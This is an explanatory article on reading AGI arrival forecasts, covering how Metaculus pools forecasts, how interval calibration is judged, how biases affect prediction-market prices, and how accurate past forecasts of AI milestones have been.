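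Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each member and numbers them from 1 (the oldest) to *N* (the newest). Forecast *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√*n*, so roughly √*N* members have to make or update a forecast to change the pooled forecast substantially. On the general-AI question, which has 1,900 forecasters, that is about 44.

These weights favour recent forecasts more than the formula might suggest. If all 1,900 forecasts still count, the newest 59 have half the total weight and the newest 200 have about 91%. The published date therefore mostly reflects the opinion of the latest couple of hundred forecasters, which helps explain how the median could move by more than two years within four months in 2026.

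Old forecasts can also expire. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the member updates or reaffirms it. On a question scheduled to stay open for 50 years, a forecast would expire after five years.

Metaculus' FAQ doesn't specify how it merges date curves after weighting them. The choice matters because two common methods can give very different widths. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, compare them:

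- The linear opinion pool, the most common method, averages the forecasters' probabilities for each date.
- Quantile averaging takes the date each forecaster gives for a percentile, such as the 25th, and averages those dates.

In one example, two forecasters' curves centre on 3 and 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging the probabilities, a method called the linear pool, gives a curve with two humps and a standard deviation of about 0.27. Averaging the quantiles gives a single hump at 3.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the disagreement no longer affects the width. The linear pool can produce intervals that are too wide, but the extra width helps if the individual forecasters are overconfident. In tests on forecasts of Covid deaths, Yu and colleagues found that either method could be better, depending on the part of the curve.

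Pooling methods also differ in how much weight they give each person. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of the field, describes equal weighting and Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions with known answers. Metaculus used to publish a second forecast that took members' track records into account, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the retired forecast had a Brier score (an average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.107, only slightly better than the ordinary community forecast's 0.108.

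The far ends of a pooled curve are less reliable than the middle. *Metaculus and medians* looks at a question on monkeypox infections in 2022. The pooled median was about 248,000, while the mean was about 1.7 million when calculated up to the 95th percentile and 4.7 million when calculated up to the 99th. The author suspected that Metaculus members had thought carefully about the middle of their curves and very little about the tails, since the site asks them to set a median and quartiles. The same is probably true of AGI dates, so a 90% interval read off the pooled curve is less reliable than the 50% interval.

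### An example with two camps

The law of total variance separates individual uncertainty from disagreement:

variance of the pooled forecast = average of the individual variances + variance of the central dates

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose half the forecasters centre on 2028 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the other half centre on 2040 with a standard deviation of 6 years. For simplicity, every forecast here is a bell curve, although real date forecasts are lopsided.

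The average of the individual variances is (4 + 36) ÷ 2 = 20. Both central dates are six years from the overall mean of 2034, so their variance is 36. The total variance is 56, so the pooled standard deviation is about 7.5 years. Disagreement accounts for 64% of the total variance (36 ÷ 56).

| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early camp | 2028 | 2 years | 2026.7 to 2029.3 |
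| Late camp | 2040 | 6 years | 2036.0 to 2044.0 |
| Pooled by averaging probabilities | 2034 | 7.5 years | 2027.9 to 2040.0 |
| Pooled by averaging quantiles | 2034 | 4 years | 2031.3 to 2036.7 |

The pooled mean is 2034, which falls in the dip between the two humps of the pooled curve. Few people in either camp expect AGI then. The early camp gives the 12 months centred on that date a 0.2% chance, and the late camp gives them 4%. Few people expect AGI in 2031 either, but it is the pooled median because the early camp gives a 93% chance of AGI by then and the late camp gives 7%.

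Averaging the forecasters' quantiles gives a 50% interval from 2031.3 to 2036.7, but on average the forecasters put only 13% of their probability in that range. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a much wider interval that contains half of their combined probability.

A group in full agreement could produce the same mean and standard deviation if every member's forecast were centred on 2034 with a standard deviation of 7.5 years. But if AGI had not arrived by the start of 2033 and there was no other news, that group's median would move to about the middle of 2038, while the divided group's would move to late 2040. The divided group's median would move further because nearly all of the early camp's predicted dates would have passed, leaving the late camp with nearly all the remaining probability.

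AGI forecasters seem to disagree deeply. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement.

The quartiles that Metaculus publishes don't show how much of the interval's width comes from disagreement between forecasters. Two humps in the pooled curve would suggest disagreement, but a single hump doesn't prove that forecasters agree. Two equally weighted bell curves of the same width merge into one hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

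### Why more forecasters don't make the date more certain

In the example, the central dates have a standard deviation of six years. If the forecasters are a random sample of similar people, the standard error of their average date is 6 ÷ √*N*, which is about seven months with 100 forecasters and about seven weeks with 1,900. The pooled standard deviation stays at 7.5 years, so adding forecasters gives a more precise estimate of what such people think on average but leaves the arrival date just as uncertain.

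Recency weighting makes the standard error larger. With Metaculus' weights, 1,900 forecasts are about as informative as 170 equally weighted ones, so the standard error of the average in this example would be five or six months.

The true error is probably larger, because the formula assumes that forecasters make independent mistakes, but members read the same news and can see the pooled forecast. In the mpox project described in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, Metaculus revealed the pooled forecast after the first ten people had forecast. If the errors in members' central dates had a correlation of 0.2, the error of the average could not fall below 6 × √0.2, or about 2.7 years, however many people joined.

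### Dashboards that combine different questions

Some websites combine several sources into one forecast, as the AGI Timelines Dashboard does with Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. The questions on those three sources concern different events, so the width of a combined band can also reflect the gaps between them.

In the reading of the two Metaculus questions from late July to late October 2026, forecasters gave a 75% chance of the first weakly general AI by 1 November 2029. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives roughly a 40% chance of the first general AI by the same day. The average of the two is about 58%, which isn't the probability of either event, of both happening by then (at most 40%), or of at least one happening by then (at least 75%).

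A reader needs to know how a dashboard calculates its combined band before treating it as a 50% or 80% interval. The dashboard could average the ends of the separate 50% intervals, which for these two questions gives a range from June 2027 to the spring of 2033. It could instead draw a band from the earliest median to the latest, September 2027 to November 2030. That band would be about half as wide, but it would measure only the gap between the two questions' medians and would have no particular probability of containing either event.

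Adding the other two sites causes more problems. A median from Kalshi's contracts depends on an assumption about the years after the last deadline, and Manifold's headline date is a mean rather than a median. In an equal average of the three dates, Manifold's ten-year jump in the spring of 2026 would move the result more than three years later, even if the other two dates stayed the same.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, faced the same problem when it pooled published forecasts of AI timelines, and it warned readers that the forecasts define the event differently. A combined date can still show the general direction of opinion, as long as the sources and weights stay the same.

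### What it takes to show that intervals are calibrated

A forecaster's 50% intervals are calibrated if about half of them contain the outcome. About a quarter of outcomes should also fall before the interval and a quarter after it. Checking this requires many intervals for questions whose answers are now known.

AGI's arrival will provide only one result, which is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. Suppose one forecaster's 50% intervals contain the outcome 50% of the time, and another's do so 42% of the time. A reader who doesn't know which of them made an AGI forecast starts by giving each a 50% probability. If AGI arrives inside the interval, the probability that the calibrated forecaster made the forecast rises only to 54%, and if AGI arrives outside, the probability for the other forecaster rises to the same figure.

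Even dozens of results may not be enough to reveal overconfidence. With 64 independent intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually have a hit rate between 38% and 62%, a range that includes the overconfident forecaster's 42%. With 400, the usual range would be 45% to 55%. Metaculus's own record on AI had 64 resolved questions, too few to rule out perfect calibration. The effective number may be smaller, because many AI questions depend on the same underlying progress, so one surprise can make many intervals miss in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

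Intervals can also have a good overall hit rate even when some of them are unreliable. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) discusses a thought experiment by Morey and colleagues in which rescuers look for a hatch in the middle of a 10-metre submarine. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and the rescuers use the stretch between them as a 50% interval. Overall, this interval contains the hatch half the time, but it does so only about 33% of the time when the bubbles are 2.5 metres apart, and always when they are more than 5 metres apart. In the same way, a platform could be calibrated across all its questions but overconfident on its long-range AI questions. Checking for this would require its hit rate on intervals for similar subjects and periods.

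### How often people's intervals contain the answer

Studies of other topics often find that intervals are too narrow, by widely varying amounts. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants gave 50% intervals for several types of question.

| Question | Intervals that contained the answer |
|---|---|
| Politicised topics, all participants | 46.6% |
| Politicised topics, partisans | 44.2% |
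| Politicised topics, moderates | 48.8% |
| Participants' own performance | 42.0% |
| A random number from 0 to 100 | 54.6% |

People were slightly underconfident about the random number, so they don't give narrow intervals for everything. The paper links overconfidence to questions whose answers people have a stake in. When AGI will arrive may well be such a question for forecasters who work in AI or have strong hopes or fears about it.

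*Predictive Credit* (2026) found much larger errors in forecasts of machine-learning experiments. Language models appear to have made these forecasts, and their 80% intervals contained only 45.8% to 53.5% of the outcomes. Giving the forecaster more information made the intervals about 21% wider on average, but they still contained far too few outcomes. If the errors followed a bell curve, an 80% interval that contained 50% of outcomes would have to be 90% wider to contain 80% of them.

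Suppose the error were milder, and the October 2025 interval had only a 42% chance of containing the arrival of general AI, like the intervals for participants' own performance. On a log-normal curve with the same median, the true 50% interval would run from about March 2028 to 2050, instead of October 2028 to June 2045. There is no direct evidence that Metaculus' interval needs this correction. The participants in the experiment were individuals, whereas a pooled interval can also include disagreement between forecasters, and the extra width could offset some or all of their overconfidence.

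## Judging whether a price shows what traders believe

On 3 April 2026, Kalshi traders priced an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2030 at 44 cents, and the median dates calculated from Kalshi's prices treated this as a 44% probability. Treating a price as a probability requires an assumption about how people bet, even in a market without fees, delays or mistakes. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders care only about expected profit and stake their entire budgets. If those budgets are equal, the price settles where it matches the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. In that model, a price of 44 cents would mean that 44% of traders put the chance above 44% and 56% put it below.

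The price doesn't depend on how far traders' beliefs are above or below it. If the optimists were barely above 44% and everyone else thought an announcement impossible, the average belief would be 0.44 × 0.44, or 19%. If the optimists were certain and everyone else was just under 44%, the average would be 69%. In general, a price *p* is compatible with any average belief from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². Both extremes are far-fetched, and in other models the price equals the average belief, provided that opinions are symmetrical and traders limit their bets in a particular way. Still, the price can differ from the average belief even without the problems described below.

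### Volume, open interest and the gap between buyers and sellers

Volume is the total amount traded since a market opened, and open interest is the value of the contracts that people still hold. Volume can exaggerate how interested traders are in a market, because the same contract can change hands many times. Volume can also include "wash trades", which leave everyone's position unchanged. In the Polymarket markets they studied, Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded as wash trading.

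AGI contracts have little open interest or trading volume. In April 2026, Kalshi's contracts on whether any company would announce AGI had open interest of a few thousand dollars or less. By June, Polymarket's contract on OpenAI had a total volume of $78,000 from 504 traders, or about $155 per trader, according to Orrery. By comparison, The Information reported that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in late 2025.

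Traders have little reason to correct the price in a small market. Someone who can buy only $3,000 of contracts at 50 cents each, and knows they are worth 60 cents, expects to gain $600. That hardly pays for a week of research, let alone for waiting several years for the payout.

The evidence on whether heavier trading makes prices more accurate is mixed. Asterisk found that it went with greater accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket, but only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, a group that includes most AGI contracts. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found no significant effect of volume on calibration in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an older exchange. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found the most bias in the least-traded fifth of contracts, but no steady improvement with volume among the rest. Christiansen (2007) ran a series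 of small markets and found them very well calibrated. Thin trading therefore probably makes a price noisier and easier to move, without biasing it in a predictable direction.

A price can be accurate even when the gap between the bid and the ask is wide. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of 1.2 billion trades, reports smaller forecast errors in markets with wider gaps, and attributes this to niche markets attracting informed specialists. AGI contracts may attract specialists too, or enthusiasts instead.

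Comparing the prices for neighbouring deadlines is a quick way to find unreliable ones. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) listed these Kalshi prices on 28 March 2026.

| Deadline for an announcement by any company | Price |
|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | 51% |
| Before July 2028 | 48% |
| Before 2029 | 56% |
| Before 2030 | 57% |
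| Before 2031 | 62% |

The July 2028 price should be at least as high as the April price, but it is three cents lower. In June, a copied listing of Kalshi's contracts had a similar problem, with "before 2030" at 72 cents and "before 2031" at 69.

Such a contradiction is real only if No on the earlier deadline and Yes on the later one together cost less than the $1 they are sure to pay. To test this, a reader needs the bid for the earlier deadline and the ask for the later one:

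cost of the pair = (100 cents − bid for the earlier deadline) + ask for the later deadline

Suppose the June prices were midpoints and each contract had a six-cent gap between bid and ask. The bid for "before 2030" would be 69 cents and the ask for "before 2031" would be 72. Betting against the first and for the second would then cost 31 + 72 = 103 cents, and lose money if the pair paid only $1. With two-cent gaps, the same bets would cost 29 + 70 = 99 cents. The prices contradict each other only if the two gaps average less than three cents, because only then does the pair cost less than $1.

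Fees would take nearly all of that profit. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an existing offer 7% of *p*(1 − *p*) dollars per contract. At that rate, a trader who bought or sold at exactly 72 and 69 cents would pay 2.9 cents in fees and keep a tenth of a cent, possibly after waiting more than three years. So probably no one could have profited from the contradiction between the June prices, but at least one of them must have been wrong by 1.5 cents or more.

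Converted into yearly chances, the March prices imply a 2% chance of an announcement in 2029 and a 12% chance in 2030, each assuming no earlier announcement. Such a jump is hard to explain, so at least one price was probably out of date.

This matters for the median because the curve is so flat there. Replacing the two contradictory prices with their average, 49.5%, puts the median in mid-July 2028. If every price were seven cents lower, the median would be at the end of 2029, almost a year and a half later. An error of that size is quite possible in a market this thin.

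### Money tied up until the deadline

Traders pay for a contract immediately but may have to wait years for the payout, when they could have earned interest on that money elsewhere. Page and Clemen use this lost interest to work out which wrong prices traders have no reason to correct.

Let *b* be what $1 would grow to at interest by the deadline. With three years left and 4% annual interest, *b* is 1.04³, or about 1.125. Someone who believes the probability is *q* can buy Yes for *p* and expect a payout of *q*, but the same money would have grown to *p* × *b* at interest. Buying Yes is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is greater than *p* × *b*. Buying No costs 1 − *p* and has an expected payout of 1 − *q*, so it is worthwhile only if 1 − *q* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*.

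For a trader who believes 5%:

- buying Yes is worthwhile only below 0.05 ÷ 1.125, or 4.4 cents;
- buying No is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.95 ÷ 1.125, or 84.5 cents, which means a Yes price above 15.5 cents.

At any price between 4.4 and 15.5 cents, this trader does better with a savings account. Most of the range lies above 5 cents because correcting an overpriced long shot means buying No, which ties up far more money than buying Yes. Even a trader who is certain the event won't happen has no reason to correct a price of 11 cents.

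The range is always 11 cents wide, but its position depends on what the trader believes. For a belief of 50% it runs from 44.4 to 55.6 cents, and for 95% it runs from 84.5 to 95.6. Prices can therefore stay closer to 50% than traders' beliefs are. Contracts on an AGI announcement differ slightly from this model because Yes pays as soon as the announcement comes, while No usually pays only at the deadline. If Yes paid out halfway to the deadline on average, the lower limit would be 4.7 cents instead of 4.4.

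Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and positions to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250, according to a help page as of 4 December 2026. The next table shows how much this helps. The third column assumes a three-year wait, and the last uses the actual wait from 3 April 2026 to the end of 2029.

| Return the trader could earn elsewhere | Interest on the position | Prices that someone who believes 5% won't correct | Beliefs that give no reason to trade at 44 cents |
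|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 4.4 to 15.5 cents | 35% to 51% |
| 4% | 3.5% | 4.9 to 6.4 cents | 43% to 45% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 4.2 to 20.9 cents | 30% to 55% |

The interest Kalshi pays nearly removes the problem for someone whose alternative is a savings account, but it does much less for someone who expects 10% a year from shares or other bets. Page and Clemen note that good traders are often in that position, because a trader who makes 2% per bet earns more than 10% from five bets in a row and gives up that return by locking money away. Intrade's distant contracts were still biased even though it paid interest on balances above $20,000.

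The interest is also less certain than the table assumes. Kalshi can change the rate at any time and calculates interest on the position's value at the last traded price. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gives the example of a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25. The trader then earns interest on $250 instead of the $500 paid. This mainly affects people who buy near the middle of the price range. Someone who buys No at 90 cents to correct the price of a long shot will usually earn interest on close to the full stake.

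In March 2026, Polymarket paid a 4% reward for holding positions, but only in 13 listed events, such as the 2028 US presidential election. None of them concerned AI. The lack of a reward mattered little for its contract on OpenAI because the deadline was less than a year away. Six months before the deadline, a trader who put the probability at 5% would not trade at prices between 4.9 and 6.8 cents.

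*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) tests this explanation on contracts whose outcome is almost certain. When such a contract trades below $1, it is mostly because traders must wait for their money and the exchange might not pay. The paper converts the shortfall into a yearly rate of return and uses that rate to adjust other prices. The adjustment reduces the apparent miscalibration of contracts that resolve far in the future, and the paper attributes a substantial share of that miscalibration, though not all of it, to delay alone.

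### Overpriced long shots and distant deadlines

Bettors on horse races have long overpaid for outsiders and underpaid for favourites. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, and studies have found it in prediction markets too. Page and Clemen compared prices with outcomes in Intrade markets that lasted between about one and 21 months. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

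Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. On average, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Interest over ten days is negligible, so having money tied up can't explain the losses on low-priced contracts.

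Their explanation is that traders disagree and slightly overestimate small probabilities. In the version of their model that fits the data, traders' average estimate is 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so for an event with a 5% chance, the average estimate is 9%. When an AGI contract has a distant deadline, traders may overestimate a small chance, and others may have no reason to correct them.

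The largest of these studies is by Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. It summarises the bias as a slope, which is easiest to understand through odds:

true odds = (market odds) to the power of the slope

A slope of 1 means that prices match outcomes, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 for trades in the last hour before a market ended and 1.32 for trades more than a month before the end. The slope for these early trades varied a great deal by topic. It was 1.73 for politics and 0.96 for entertainment.

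AGI doesn't fit naturally into any of Le's six categories, so the next table applies three different slopes to Kalshi's prices for an OpenAI announcement on 3 April 2026.

| Deadline | Price | Corrected with the entertainment slope (0.96) | With the average slope (1.32) | With the politics slope (1.73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 27% | 20% | 14% |
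| Before 2030 | 44% | 44% | 42% | 40% |

Correcting for long-shot bias could cut the probability for 2026 by two-thirds, but it barely changes the probability for 2030. If the yearly chance from 2028 and 2029 continues, the median moves from October 2030 to late November with the average slope, and to January 2031 with the politics slope. The bias therefore matters for the chance of an announcement this year, but readers who want a median date can mostly ignore it.

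These corrected figures are only illustrations. They leave out a second term in Le's formula, which adjusts for prices that are too high or too low overall. Le also groups together all contracts with more than a month to run, so one with four years left is treated the same as one with six weeks left. About half of the variation in the slopes appears to be statistical noise.

A market can forecast well on average and still overprice its long shots, so the overall accuracy that exchanges tend to advertise doesn't rule out a bias at low prices. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) makes this point about election markets, which have beaten opinion polls over long periods.

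### What a payout is worth if AGI arrives

A trader who buys Yes on AGI wins money only in a future where AGI exists. If everyone is much richer by then, an extra dollar may matter less. If AI has caused a catastrophe, the winner may not be able to collect or spend it. Traders who think this way will pay less for Yes than the probability they assign to AGI would justify.

Suppose a trader values a dollar in a future with AGI at *k* times a dollar in a future without it. Buying Yes at price *p* gains 1 − *p* with probability *q*, in the future where dollars are worth *k*, and loses *p* otherwise. The highest price worth paying is:

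*p* = *qk* ÷ (*qk* + 1 − *q*)

Turning the formula around gives the belief behind a price:

*q* = *p* ÷ (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

| Value of a dollar if AGI arrives (*k*) | Belief behind a 44-cent price |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 47% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 28% |

The second row fits a trader who sees a 10% chance that AGI would kill everyone at once and otherwise expects life to continue as before. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario with an immediate 10% risk of extinction, and calculates that a society should give up 70% or more of its yearly consumption to remove that risk. The same risk moves the belief behind a contract price by only three points. A catastrophe can therefore have a small effect on a price even if it matters enormously. A large reduction in *k* would more likely come from extreme prosperity.

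The value of a dollar could also rise. People who expect AI to take their jobs might want money most in exactly that future, and could buy Yes as a kind of insurance. Someone with cash just after the arrival of AGI might also find unusually good investments. Nobody knows which group dominates among traders, so it's unclear whether the true belief is above or below the price. (Forecasts based on interest rates depend on similar reasoning about the value of future money.)

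This problem is probably minor for the contracts that exist today, because they pay out when a company makes an announcement, and the economy may be much the same that day. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026 without any noticeable effect on what a dollar could buy. The problem would be much larger for a contract that paid out only after, say, a year of 30% economic growth.

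### Insiders, manipulators and people with a stake

Inside knowledge makes it easier to bet on an announcement than on a scientific result, because someone schedules the announcement. Employees of an AI company may know weeks ahead what executives plan to say. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop staff from betting on confidential information.

Research on Polymarket suggests that a small, well-informed minority of accounts largely sets prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.72 million accounts in which Gómez-Cram and colleagues attributed most of the price discovery to 3.14% of them and identified 1,950 that might have traded on non-public information. The 2026 paper also reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a deadline, the usual form of an AGI contract.

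*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. The indictment, on 23 April 2026, accused an army sergeant of using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 from 13 Polymarket trades.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading hurts other traders but makes prices more accurate, which would help people who only want to read the price. This is convincing for a contract that expires within months. It is less convincing for a contract on 2030, because an OpenAI employee may know the company's plans for next month but can't know about an announcement that nobody has planned yet. Outsiders who expect to trade against insiders may also stay away, which would leave the market even thinner. Readers also can't get ahead of the price by following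 successful accounts. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts made most of the profit from timing, but that their trades gave no warning of events within days beyond what current prices already gave.

Some people can decide the outcome as well as know it. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended an earnings call by reciting a list of words because people had bet on whether he would say them. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a prank on a market worth about $50,000. An executive at an AI company could settle a contract on an announcement with one sentence, though the company's reputation is worth far more than the few thousand dollars available. If executives did act on such a motive, the price could still be a correct probability that the announcement will happen, but it would have less to do with AI.

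Other people may trade to influence the price. A company seeking investors could benefit from a headline saying that traders expect AGI soon, and a sceptic could benefit from the opposite headline. According to Orrery, Polymarket's contract on OpenAI had only $9,139 of liquidity in June 2026, so moving its price temporarily would have been cheap.

It is less clear how long such a push would last. Page and Clemen review several experiments in which markets resisted manipulation, as well as a successful attempt on the Iowa Electronic Market, a small academic exchange. Manipulators can even make a price more accurate, because the chance to profit by betting against them attracts other traders. Manipulation occasionally worked in Christiansen's markets, but only in very small ones. The market for an AGI contract is often very small, and traders who correct the price may wait years for their profit,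 so it is easier to manipulate than a busy election market. A sudden price move without any news is suspect, especially if it reverses within days.

### Disputes over settlement

A contract pays according to the exchange's decision, so its price includes the chance of a surprising decision. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a clear AGI announcement this year and a 10% chance of an ambiguous one, which would settle as Yes half the time. A contract that pays $1 for Yes is then worth 2 + 5 = 7 cents, and 5 of those cents depend on how the exchange would interpret the ambiguous announcement.

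The two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, handle doubtful cases differently. Kalshi's staff decide them. A rule change that Kalshi filed with its regulator also lets the exchange divide the money between the two sides if it can't determine the outcome, for example because data are missing. Polymarket disputes can go to a vote of UMA token holders, in which the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners. Each voter therefore has a reason to guess how the others will vote, and the easiest guess is normally that they will vote for the true outcome.

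Settling a market by vote can fail. Astral Codex Ten describes what it regards as a real failure in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Holders of Yes contracts pressed for a vote when Polymarket's employees were away, and the final vote was 99% for Yes, although the apparent agreement had collapsed. Astral Codex Ten sees honest ambiguity in another market, where traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that some news organisations called a suit, and voters changed sides several times before they settled on No.

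Fan and colleagues dated 208 conflict events by the first news report that met the settlement rules, and those dates gave the same outcome as Polymarket in 98% of the related markets. But they excluded events that depended on statements, and an AGI announcement is a statement about a term with no agreed definition, so the rate of disagreement for AGI contracts is probably higher than 2%.

### What play-money and scored platforms avoid, and what they lose

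Manifold and Metaculus avoid several of these problems. Manifold's play money, mana, can't go into a savings account, so a trader who locks it up loses only the chance to use it in other Manifold markets. Metaculus members don't tie up anything. Insiders and manipulators can't win cash on either site. Both sites also host questions about what AI systems can do, so their forecasts depend less on what a company chooses to announce.

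Play-money markets offer no financial reward for correcting a mistake. It is unclear how much this matters. Christiansen's markets worked well with no incentives at all, but they were small and ran during a single summer, so participants didn't have to stay interested for years. Play money also doesn't prevent thin trading, as the ten-year jump in Manifold's headline date in spring 2026 suggests.

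Ambiguous rules and the value of winning after AGI arrives affect forecasts on every kind of platform. A Metaculus member who thinks nobody will care about forecasting scores in a world with AGI has little to gain from being right about an early date. If they wanted only to maximise the value of their score, they would report *qk* ÷ (*qk* + 1 − *q*) under the logarithmic scoring rule, the same formula as for a trader. Someone who believes there is a 44% chance of AGI before 2030 (*q* = 0.44), and cares half as much about their score if it happens (*k* = 0.5), would report 28%.

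## How accurate forecasts of AI milestones have been

Nobody can score a forecast of when general AI will arrive until it arrives. But many forecasts of narrower events, including benchmark scores, company revenue and a mathematics medal, can now be scored, and their accuracy has varied by type of forecaster.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored in October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of progress with predictions by superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events), the general public, AI experts, the heads of AI companies, and himself.

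Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

Some of the figures come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
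| Top score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
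| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (the *AI 2027* scenario) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Todd had forecast higher scores than most people on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030.

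Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also thought about benchmark gains in percentage points, although low scores tend to multiply. A rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first and then expects a score of 10% to rise only to 12% will guess far too low.

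The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd's comparison is somewhat biased towards finding underestimates, because he wrote it two months before the end of 2026. A year-end forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as a score passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. His median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out too high. For three of his formal forecasts, the result fell inside his interval, and the two that missed were both much too slow. The sample is small,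 and he scored the forecasts himself.

Some forecasts of slow change were right. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this point, and there hasn't been one. A forecast can also be too slow on one measure and too fast overall. *AI 2027* gave a revenue figure that was much too low, yet Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario.

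### The 2022 tournament, and how the Brier score works

A longer test comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. When the organisers scored the forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), 38 of the questions had known outcomes.

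Forecasters were asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%.

The usual measure of error for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

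- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835
- Someone who answered 50%: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0 and the worst possible one has a score of 1, so the superforecasters and the experts both did very badly on this question. If AI had failed to win gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both nearly perfect. A single Brier score is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and analysts average scores over many questions.

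The other three AI results in the tournament were scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once. But however closely the outcomes were linked, the chance of all four could not have been higher than that of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for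 the superforecasters' results and a possible but unlikely one for the experts'.

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So a general tendency to underestimate technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

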